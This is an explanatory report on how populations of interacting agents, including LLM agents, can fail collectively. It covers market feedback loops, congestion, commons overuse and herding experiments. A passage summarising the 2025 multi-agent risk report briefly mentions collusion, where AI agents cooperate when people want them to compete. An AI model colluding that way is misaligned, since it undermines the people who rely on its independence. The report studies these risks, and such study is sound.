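# Emergent dynamics and cascading failures in large populations of interacting agents

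## How a population can fail when none of its members does

Large groups of people or machines sometimes fail even though each member acts reasonably. Investors who sell to limit their losses can turn a dip into a crash, and drivers who brake in good time can start a traffic jam. Economists, engineers and epidemiologists have studied such failures for decades, mostly in separate literatures. More recently, researchers have begun to study them among AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a brokerage account.

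In the broad sense used across these fields, an agent is a program or person that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A population is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, either directly or through something they share, such as a price or a server. A thousand copies of a trading program running on unconnected computers become a population if they are all given accounts at the same exchange, even though their code hasn't changed.

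In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the agent who takes it. A trader who sells pushes the price down slightly for every other holder and bears almost none of that cost. One such push is harmless, but trouble can start when the other holders respond to it, because their responses also move the price.

Feedback occurs when the output of a system returns as part of its input. Negative feedback shrinks a disturbance, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a room that has become too warm. Positive feedback enlarges it. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) argue that this kind of danger arises in financial markets when individuals react to their environment and their actions also change that environment. They argue that the standard risk models of the time treated markets like roulette, where a player can ignore the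 other bettors, when markets are more like poker, where a player cannot.

### An invented market with 200 traders

Loop gain, a measure of feedback strength, is the size of the response to a disturbance divided by the size of the disturbance.

In an imaginary market, every trading agent responds to a price move by trading in the same direction, with just enough weight to move the price by a further 0.5% of that move. If bad news lowers the price by 1%, a single agent's selling lowers it by another 0.005 percentage points, too little to notice. A hundred agents together lower it by another half a point, so the loop gain, the ratio of each round's price move to the one before, is 0.5. The agents then respond to that half-point fall by lowering the price a further quarter of a point, then an eighth, and so on. The total fall is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2%. For any loop gain g below 1, the total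 is the original shock multiplied by 1/(1 − g).

| Agents in the market | Loop gain | Total move, as a multiple of the shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 180 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 190 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 199 | 0.995 | 200 |
| 200 or more | 1 or more | no limit |

The first hundred agents double the shock, and going from 180 to 190 doubles it again. At 200 agents, each round of selling is as large as the one before, and above 200 each round is larger, so total selling grows without limit. In a real market, this growth would end when the agents ran out of shares or outside buyers stepped in.

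The agents in the bottom row follow the same rule as the agent in the top row. A tester who put ten of them into a simulated market would see the shock grow by 5% and would probably pass them. The tester could predict the crash by measuring one agent's 0.5% response and multiplying, but only if they also knew how many such agents will trade and whether they all watch the same price. Testing one agent can't reveal either fact.

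The table also assumes that all the agents respond to a price change in the same direction. If half of the 200 agents bought whenever the price fell, with the same weight, the responses would cancel and the loop gain would be zero. The mix of strategies therefore matters as much as the number of agents. Danielsson and Shin give a similar account of the 1987 stock market crash. Many funds then used portfolio insurance, a hedging technique that requires them to sell shares as prices fall and buy as prices rise. Danielsson and Shin expect this to have little or no effect on prices when the user is small or when other traders hold varied positions. By October 1987, formal portfolio insurance programs covered about $100 billion, around 3% of the value of the market. The market fell about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. Under their hedging models, the funds should have sold about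 $12 billion of shares over those days, but they had sold only about $4 billion by the time the market opened on Monday, 19 October.

### The same arithmetic on a footbridge

London's Millennium Bridge is a physical example, with better measurements than markets usually allow. It opened on 10 June 2000 and within moments began to sway sideways, badly enough that some people clung to the rails. It then stayed shut for over 18 months. Arup, its engineers, later tested it with walkers. Danielsson and Shin report that the sway grew only slightly as the number of walkers rose to 156, then sharply when ten more were added.

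Their explanation, like most popular ones, is that the crowd falls into step. The deck moves, everybody shifts their stance at the same moment, and the shared shift moves the deck further. In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) keep the feedback between walkers and deck but don't require the walkers to synchronise. Observations from almost 30 bridges contain little evidence of synchronised footsteps, and in the most definitive study they found, only 20% of walkers were in time with the deck.

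In this account, the walkers can be completely out of step. Say two people are pushing sideways on the deck with equal and opposite force when it drifts to the left. The drift changes the angle of each person's leg, so one push weakens while the other strengthens, and the leftover force points the way the deck is already moving. On average, each walker adds a little energy to the sway. If c is the damping of the empty bridge (how strongly it resists swaying) and each walker subtracts an average amount s, then N walkers leave a damping of c − Ns. The damping reaches zero at N = c/s, and beyond that number the sway grows exponentially.

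For a steady push at the bridge's natural frequency, the size of the sway is inversely proportional to the damping, so N walkers multiply it by 1/(1 − Ns/c). This is the same formula as in the invented market, with Ns/c in place of the loop gain.

The evidence from bridges, which can sway even when people aren't walking in step, suggests that a population of varied, uncoordinated software agents isn't safe from this sort of failure. The agents need not be copies of each other or act at the same moment, so long as their responses, on average, add to the disturbance. This also explains why adding dampers to the bridge worked, whereas telling people to break step would have done little.

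### What "emergent" means

The loop gain of 0.9 in the invented market is a property of the 180 agents and the price that connects them, and no single agent has it. Researchers call such a property emergent because it arises from the interactions between members and is absent from each member alone. It can still be calculated from the parts, in this case by multiplication. When the whole is harder to predict, the usual reason is that nobody knows the parts or their connections well enough.

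*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines the idea more precisely for language models. It describes "emergent systemic risk" as a collective property that evaluators cannot observe by testing one model, that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and that makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. The crash of the 200 traders meets all these conditions. The paper proposes measures, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents, but leaves experiments to future work.

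The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, a unit in a course on cooperation among AI systems, suggests game theory as a rough guide when there are only a few agents and every encounter matters a great deal, as with two negotiators. It recommends the study of complex systems for risks that build up from a very large number of encounters, each of which may matter little.

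### Cascades and common-mode failures

A cascade is a failure or a choice that spreads, because each agent it reaches makes others more likely to follow. The crash in the invented market is one. In a common-mode failure many agents also fail together, but only because they share a cause, and nothing passes from one to another. (It can therefore strike the thousand unconnected computers as well, which no cascade can.)

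Suppose the price in the invented market halves one afternoon. Perhaps the 200 agents were reacting to each other's selling, or perhaps they all contain the same date bug, which made them sell everything at three o'clock and would have done so without any price data. The price chart and the list of agents that lost money may look much the same either way.

The cascade and the date bug need different remedies. An operator can weaken the reactions that drive the cascade, for instance by capping how much each agent may sell in response to a fall, or by admitting agents that buy when the others sell. Halting trading also helps, because it breaks the loop. With the date bug, a halt only delays the problem, because the agents will sell when the market reopens unless somebody patches them. A patch won't stop the cascade, because the code contains no mistake. Buying the agents from 200 different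 vendors protects against the bug, but not against the cascade if each vendor's product still responds to a fall with the same half a per cent.

When many people fall ill at once, epidemiologists also have to work out whether they shared a source or infected one another. The Merck Veterinary Manual's *Epidemic curve, common point source* shows a foodborne outbreak in which everyone was exposed at the same time and place, so cases appear suddenly and close together. Its *Epidemic curve, propagated source* shows a contagious disease, in which cases infect further cases, often through several cycles. Investigators withdraw the food in the first situation and separate the patients in the second. The shape of the curve helps them choose, but it can mislead. CDC, the US public health agency, uses a Salmonella outbreak of 2008–2009 as a training example. Cases rose gradually and levelled off between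 mid-October and mid-December, which a beginner might mistake for contagion, but the cases continued because people kept eating contaminated peanut butter.

Timing is likely to be an even weaker clue with software, because agents may go through a whole cycle of reactions between two log entries. A better test is to cut the connections between agents. If they keep failing when they can no longer observe one another, they share a cause. Often the failure will come from both a shared cause and the agents' reactions to one another, since agents that share a fault or habit also tend to react alike, which raises the loop gain.

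### What the 2025 report claimed

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, Cooperative AI Foundation, February 2025) brings these ideas together for AI agents. It sorts failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where people want them to compete). It also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Two of the factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, concern the subject of this report.

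The report uses the term "network effects" for cases where small changes in agents, or in who is connected to whom, dramatically change the behaviour of the whole group. It predicts that AI will make networks faster, more densely connected and, because software is easy to copy, larger. Its central warning is that a system may work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally.

In a small experiment that illustrates this, researchers had GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Spread evenly, that is a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite, which a test of one rewrite might well miss. The result is suggestive at best, because some of the styles (for teenagers, or humorous) encourage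 leaving facts out, and a chain of rewrites has no feedback loop.

Hammond and colleagues use the term "destabilising dynamics" for what can go wrong when agents keep adapting to each other. Their best-known example of a feedback loop is the 2010 Flash Crash. Other examples are theoretical. Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, is guaranteed to find the best strategy under modest conditions when one agent learns alone, but several agents using it against each other can cycle through strategies forever. In some mathematical models of learning, chaos (behaviour so sensitive to its starting point that nobody can forecast it) becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the leading AI systems of the time, and they note that most of the research had used simple programs in small, abstract games.

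They also write in their conclusion, about the whole list, that "the majority of these risks have not yet emerged". So the report is best read as a forecast. It uses evidence from older algorithms, power grids and markets to predict the behavior of a kind of population that hardly existed in early 2025.

### The populations of late 2026

Some systems of interacting AI agents already exist. Programmers run coding teams in which one agent plans, others write and another reviews. Bisconti and colleagues describe the software frameworks behind such teams, which give language models roles such as planner, critic and executor. Shopping agents compare offers and place orders for a customer. In finance, Hammond and colleagues reported in 2025 that groups of agents were already trading assets worth millions of dollars, though such groups were relatively rare.

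Most interaction between AI agents happens out of public view. The large exception is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026, where AI agents, each set up by a human owner, post, comment and vote. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented there between 27 January and 6 October 2026, producing 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments.

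*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives a much larger number, over two million registered agents. But accounts are easy to register. De Marzo and colleagues found that only about 12% of the 1.5 million accounts in the platform's own count had ever been active, and they cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz that traced those 1.5 million to some 17,000 human operators. Activity peaked near 124,000 agents a week around the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found 3,479 distinct authors in the 15 days to 3 May, and notes that outsiders cannot verify that every account is a machine.

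Loop gain depends on how much these agents affect one another, not on how many there are. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook up to the end of July with half a year of early Reddit. Of Moltbook's 183,565 users, 45,507 had ever written a comment, about a quarter, against some 41% on Reddit. Exchanges on Moltbook looked more like broadcasts than conversations, with few replies in return. This hints that its agents mostly don't engage with one another and that a disturbance among them might die out quickly. The evidence is weak, however, because it covers only what agents wrote, and an agent can read a post and act on it elsewhere without commenting.

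## Congestion and overuse of shared resources

Agents who know all the facts and choose correctly for themselves can still overuse a road, a server or a fishery, because each ignores the harm its use does to the others. Congestion can happen without mistakes, imitation or a trigger like the bad news that started the crash in the invented market.

### Two roads

The usual example of congestion is a modern version of one the economist Arthur Pigou gave in 1920. Drivers going from one town to another can choose between a wide road and a narrow one. The wide road takes an hour however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it, so it takes an hour if everyone uses it and less otherwise.

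The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so every driver takes it and every trip takes an hour. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. If someone assigned half of the drivers to each road, the wide road would still take an hour, but the narrow one would take 30 minutes. The average trip would take 45 minutes, and nobody would be worse off. However, the drivers assigned to the wide road would switch to the narrow one if they were free to choose.

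The price of anarchy is the total cost when every agent minimizes its own cost, divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) attributes such waste to externalities, an explanation it traces back to 1849.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that selfish routing can raise total delay to at most 4/3 of the minimum possible in a network of any size or shape, provided that the delay on every link rises in a straight line with traffic. The proof assumes that each agent is a negligible part of the traffic, as a single car is. If agents instead carry equal, sizeable loads that they can't split between routes, the worst case with linear delays rises to 2.5 times the minimum.

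Many computer systems run well until they are nearly full and then slow abruptly. If the narrow road behaves this way, taking x¹⁰ hours instead of x, all the drivers still choose it and still need an hour, but the best possible average falls to about 0.28 hours, a ratio of 3.5. With x¹⁰⁰ the ratio is about 18, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises. Roughgarden and Tardos proved a weaker guarantee for any delay that never falls as traffic grows: the total travel time of selfish drivers is at most that of twice as many drivers routed optimally.

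Spare capacity limits the delay caused by selfish routing. According to lecture slides by Roughgarden (2009), if a fraction β of every link's capacity stays unused, this delay is at most ½(1 + 1/√β) times the best possible. The slides describe 10% spare capacity as enough for near-optimal routing, which seems generous because the formula then still allows about twice the best possible delay.

### A new road that slows everyone

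In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road can make every journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same kinds of road in reverse order. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

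Now the authorities build a link from A to B with almost no travel time. Even if all 4,000 drivers take the road to A, they reach B in 40 minutes, compared with 45 by the direct road. The same reasoning applies to the second half of the trip. So everyone drives from Start to A to B to End, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to one of the old routes would need 85.

A planner could use the link to bring the average down slightly, to about 64.7 minutes, by sending exactly 500 drivers over it. But those 500 would arrive in 45 minutes while the other 3,500 took 67.5, so the others would start using the link too.

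The effect also occurs outside traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a weight hanging from an arrangement of springs and strings governed by equivalent equations. Cutting one of the taut strings makes the weight rise.

### Guessing what the others will do

The price of anarchy applies to agents who have reached an equilibrium. Commuters who drive the same route every day may reach one, but agents who must guess each time what the others will do may never settle.

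*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) uses the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They know only past attendance. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night they all go, and if they all expect a crowd they all stay at home.

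Arthur simulated people who each held several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and who acted on whichever had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60. The rules in use kept changing, but on average about 40% predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer. Zambrano (2004) later analysed the problem as a game and linked this behaviour to its mixed Nash equilibria, in which people choose at random with fixed probabilities.

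The result depends on people having different rules. Arthur notes that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week. He leaves open what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. If they also broke ties the same way, they would always all go or all stay home.

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the bar problem into the minority game. In each round, an odd number of agents, N, each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. The agents see only which side won in each of the last m rounds. Each agent has a few fixed strategies, usually two, and every strategy is a table that lists a choice for each of the 2ᵐ possible histories. The agent plays whichever strategy would have done best so far.

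In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo ran the minority game, in which agents win by choosing the less popular of two options, with 101 agents. They measured how far the split between the options swung from even. Large swings are wasteful because few agents win. When agents had short memories, the swings were much larger than if every agent had tossed a coin. The swings were smallest at a memory of six rounds, where they were below the coin-toss level, and grew back towards that level with longer memories.

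To see why short memories do so badly, suppose the history "left, left, right" comes up for the first time. The agents split roughly evenly, and right happens to win. Every strategy whose move for this history is right gains a point. The next time the history comes up, an agent goes left only if left is the move in both of its strategies, which is true of about a quarter of the agents. The other 75% go right and lose. The strategies whose move is left then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the cycle starts again.

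With 1,001 agents, this puts about 250 too many on one side, whereas coin tosses would typically miss an even split by about 16. In general, the swings grow in proportion to the number of agents, N, when memories are short and to √N when they are long. *Minority Games*, a review (Yeung and Zhang, 2008), puts the boundary at 2ᵐ/N ≈ 0.34 for agents with two strategies, where m is the number of past rounds each agent remembers. Below this boundary, there are so few distinct strategies that many agents hold the same ones and move together. A population ten times larger needs about three more rounds of memory to avoid this. Giving every agent more strategies to choose from generally makes the swings worse.

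Cavagna, in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, argued from simulations that the game's distinctive features don't depend on agents remembering its real history. Agents who receive a random string instead produce almost the same swings, as long as they all receive the same string. *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* disputes this for very crowded games, where the ratio is below about 0.2. On either view, agents can crowd together merely because they react to a common signal in a limited number of ways, even if the signal is meaningless. Retry storms, in which many programs repeat a failed request at once, are a related problem. Yeung and Zhang report that in the crowded regime the swings shrink when agents choose with some randomness instead of strictly following their best strategy.

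### Stocks that can run out

A fishery may not recover from overfishing, whereas a congested road recovers once the cars have left. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this kind of lasting overuse famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. In his example, a herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps all of the profit and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Every herder therefore has an incentive to add more cows, and together they ruin the pasture.

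The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that this outcome isn't inevitable. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that her 1990 work and later research found many cases in which groups devised their own rules, monitoring and institutions and sustained the resource. Her examples include mountain pastures in Switzerland and irrigation systems in Spain. Unlike the herders in Hardin's example, who act alone, real herders can often watch, persuade and punish each other.

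GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, put language models in the herders' position. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a stock such as a lake of fish for up to 12 rounds and can talk between harvests. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units, each agent privately decides how much to take, and the remainder doubles, up to that limit. The five agents can therefore take 10 units each per round indefinitely, but if they take 11 each, they empty the lake in the fourth round.

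Few models of that time kept the shared stock from collapsing, though larger commercial models did so more often. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to the models' inability to reason about the long-term effects of harvesting.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gave five agents in a GovSim fishery something closer to Ostrom's institutions. After each harvest, the agents discussed possible rules, wrote them as short computer programs and voted on them. A rule could penalise large catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. In the harshest setting, fishing alone couldn't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. They could foresee the collapse but couldn't agree to act. It's hard to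 call this simply bad behaviour, since acting meant removing a member of the group.

### Larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied large groups of agents that couldn't communicate or identify each other. They asked three small commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games, half of the strategies with a collective attitude and half with a selfish one. Each model then turned its strategies into code, which played the games.

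In one experiment, 512 simulated users each chose a model and an attitude, played in groups of 4 or 64, and tended to copy users who had scored better. The table shows the group's total reward after 2,000 generations of copying, on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible total) to 100% (the highest).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harvesting a stock that regrows | 91% | 15% |
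| Paying into a fund that benefits everyone | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster if half the group contributes | 57% | 23% |

One reason for the gap may lie in the rules of the harvesting game. An agent that harvests intensively takes twice as much as one that holds back. If one agent does this in the first round, the stock starts the next round about 16% lower in a group of 4, but less than 1% lower in a group of 64. The agent gains the same extra harvest in either group but bears much less of the damage in the larger one. Another reason, according to Willis and colleagues, is that a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators, who then score well and attract imitators.

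In the harvesting game, groups of 64 whose strategies all came from Gemini reached only about 50% even with a collective attitude, although the other two models did well under the same conditions. The study used low reasoning effort and allowed only two actions per round, so it is better evidence about the effect of group size than about how any particular product would behave.

### Whether more capable agents do better together

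Better reasoning probably helps agents work out how fast a shared lake refills, but it may not help when success depends on agents choosing differently from one another. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even though doing so required no sacrifice.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four language-model agents decided in each round whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. With four agents and two units, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies overloaded it in 53.8%. Four agents tossing coins would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

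The coin is a demanding comparison, however. Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximise their own score, and the scoring rewards an agent for requesting when there is room and for holding back when there isn't. If four selfish players all randomise at the same rate, each requests about 65% of the time at equilibrium, which overloads the system in about 57% of rounds. So the smaller models did roughly what self-interest predicts, and only the larger ones did worse. Even that difference is uncertain, because the runs also varied in the agents' prompted personalities and the amount of added randomness. Personality could matter a great deal. In runs with larger models, three agents and one unit, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

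Communication between agents doesn't necessarily prevent overuse. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), Mori and Johnson report that attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity even though the 20 agents could talk and form groups.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) proposes that whether more sophisticated agents reduce overload depends on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. Johnson ran seven agents on very small, old models such as GPT-2 and varied the capacity from one unit to six. A mix of models that learned from experience overloaded the system more often than simple agents that made requests at random when capacity was below about half the number of agents, but brought overload close to zero when capacity was above about 0.6 of that number. The simple agents had an advantage,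 however, because Johnson set their request rate to match the capacity exactly, while the others had to learn from results.

Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed. With a capacity of one unit, the most successful type won 84% of rounds, even though the system overloaded in 91.5% of them. Because holding back during an overload also counts as a win, these agents must have won at least three quarters of all rounds without getting the resource. Those wins would be of little use to a device that needs the resource to work.

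### Tolls

The classical remedy is to charge each user for the delay it causes to others. If a road takes t(x) hours when its traffic is x, one more car delays the rest by a total of x·t′(x), which is the number of cars multiplied by the extra delay to each. Roughgarden and Tardos restate a result from the 1950s and 1960s that, under mild conditions, the selfish equilibrium is also the best possible flow if every user faces t(x) + x·t′(x) instead of t(x).

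In Pigou's example, the right toll on the narrow road is worth half an hour. When the drivers split evenly, the half-hour drive on the narrow road plus the toll equals the hour on the wide road, so nobody gains by switching. In the Braess example, a toll worth 22.5 minutes on each narrow road keeps the number of drivers on the new link at 500.

Tolls don't automatically make drivers better off. In Pigou's example, each driver's travel time and toll together still amount to the equivalent of an hour, and the value of the time saved goes to whoever collects the toll. The drivers gain only if they get some of the revenue back.

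To set the toll, an operator has to know how steeply delay rises with load, the load at the best split, and how much an hour is worth to users. That value may vary widely among AI agents sharing a server, since an overnight backup can wait but a payment may not be able to. Auctions can reveal some of this information. Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, describe an auction in which agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity and the price per unit is the sum of the bids divided by the capacity. They add that selfish bidders still need to coordinate in some way to reach the best outcome.

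Tolls are hardest to set on systems that slow down abruptly as load rises, where selfish use can also waste the most. The right toll there is close to zero at moderate load and very high at slightly heavier load, so a small error in forecasting the load can make the toll far too high or too low. Updating the toll after every round could help, but it would also give all the agents a common signal to react to, similar to the one that leads them to crowd together in the minority game. A fixed rate limit requires less information, but it applies equally to an urgent payment and a backup that could wait.

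## Herding, information cascades and conformity

Patients waiting for a transplant sometimes turn down a good kidney because earlier patients in the queue turned it down. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses this as an example of people relying on one another's choices. This is sensible up to a point, since the earlier patients may have known something about the kidney. But if the second and third patients refused only because those before them did, the three refusals provide no more evidence than the first alone.

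Herding means following the choices of others instead of one's own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that herding can lead a population to the wrong choice even if everyone in it reasons perfectly. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently showed the same thing.

### How an information cascade starts

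Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a new product, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The gain from adopting a good product equals the loss from adopting a bad one. Each person runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not those people's test results.

Ada chooses first. She has only her own test result, so she follows it, and her choice reveals that result. Ben chooses second. If his result agrees with Ada's, he makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

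Suppose Ada and Ben both adopt, and the third person, Cleo, gets a bad test result. Ada's result must have been good, and Ben's probably was, although he may have had a bad result and tossed the coin. If the product is good, the chance that both adopt is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If it is bad, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. The two adoptions therefore favour a good product by about 3 to 1, while Cleo's own test favours a bad one by only 7 to 3. Together, they give a 57% chance that the product is good, so she adopts.

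Cleo would also have adopted after a good result, so Dan learns nothing from her choice. He is then in the same position as she was and does the same, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, a run of choices that no longer depend on the private information of the people making them. Two early rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If Ada and Ben choose differently, their choices cancel out and Cleo decides as if she were first.

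When the product is good, the first two people start a correct cascade with probability 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases, the process starts again with the next two people. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. The share of populations that eventually end up in the wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%, and by symmetry the same holds for a bad product. For tests of any accuracy p, the chance that a correct cascade eventually forms is p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)].

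If the same people voted simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices, every test result would count. The table compares the two procedures when each test is 70% accurate.

| Number of people | Chance that a majority vote is wrong | Chance that the last person in the sequence is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 26% |
| 11 | 8% | 25% |
| 25 | 2% | 25% |
| 101 | about 0.001% | 25% |

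Watching others raises a person's accuracy only from 70% to 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate in their 2021 survey that, in this model, watching others never yields even half of the possible improvement, however accurate the private tests are. The same two good and two bad results lead everybody to adopt if the good ones come first and to reject if the bad ones do.

A cascade of this kind is easy to break. Even after 10,000 people have adopted, the odds implied by their choices are still only the 3 to 1 that Ada and Ben established. If somebody publishes one bad test result, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, and the next person's choice again depends on their own test. Conventions such as driving on the right are harder to break because people benefit from doing what others do.

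The 25% figure depends on several assumptions. Wrong cascades would fall to about 16% if people with evenly balanced evidence followed their own test instead of tossing a coin, because each choice would reveal more. They would become more common if the first person were slightly better informed, because Ben would always defer to her and the whole population would act on a single test. The 2021 survey notes that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits this kind of deference.

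Cascades also usually depend on people having only a few options. If people reported a probability instead of a yes or no, their reports would normally shift a little with their private results, and later people could infer the evidence from them. In Banerjee's model, cascades occur even though people can choose any point on a line, because only the exact right point earns a reward. Copying a point that someone may have known to be right is therefore better than choosing one next to it.

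### Running the same music market several times

It's hard to show that a hit song owes its success to herding, because nobody can rerun history to see whether a different song wins. Salganik, Dodds and Watts approximated such reruns in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006). They let 14,341 participants download songs by unknown bands on a site that became known as the Music Lab. Each of their two experiments offered the same 48 songs in nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, participants saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. In the ninth they saw no counts, so its downloads showed each song's appeal without social influence.

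Showing download counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable, especially when the page listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008) reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the most appealing songs eventually recovered, which suggests that people's own tastes still had some influence.

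### The Music Lab with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the experiment for 168,480 language-model agents. They tested each of 13 models in 17 worlds. One world had 1,440 agents who saw no counts, and the other 16 had 720 agents each, who saw them. All the agents in a world ran on the same model but were assigned different ages, genders, countries and music tastes.

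A song generator wrote the songs for the experiment, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each agent looked at 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics without hearing any music, and decided which to recommend. Its recommendations were added to the songs' counts before the next agent's turn. Under "weak influence" the titles appeared in random order beside their counts, and under "strong influence" the most recommended titles came first.

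With counts, all 13 populations moved away from their independent choices, whereas two random halves of a population without counts made almost identical choices overall. Hashemi and colleagues measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all songs of p × log(p/q), where p is a song's share of recommendations in a world with counts and q is its share in the world without them. The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. Its average was about nine times the figure for people in the original experiment under weak influence, and four times under strong influence.

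Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, herded less than other models, whose divergence was 2.4 times as large under weak influence and 3.2 times as large under strong influence. The other models' parallel worlds also differed from one another nearly twice as much. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure under strong influence, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had more than eight times the human divergence.

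The table shows how well two measures predicted a song's success in the worlds with counts: its appeal in the world without counts, and its share of recommendations among the first 30 agents. The study compares this early share with the song's share among all later agents. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means none.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
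| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

The gap between the two correlations is stronger evidence of herding than the high correlation with the first 30 agents alone. Copies of one model have similar tastes, so early agents would predict later ones fairly well even if no agent saw any counts. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking, and the songs' independent appeal hardly mattered.

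People also corrected their early mistakes more reliably than the models did. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations (or downloads, for people) into an earlier and a later half and checked whether the later half was closer to independent appeal. The later half was closer in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the models, the change varied in direction and averaged about zero under strong influence. Some of the better models may have had little to correct because they stayed close to their independent choices from the start. Hashemi and colleagues also acknowledge that 720 agents may be too few to show a slow correction.

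Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to herd less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of the 13 models tested. But most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, and 13 models are too few to tell whether capability or reasoning mattered.

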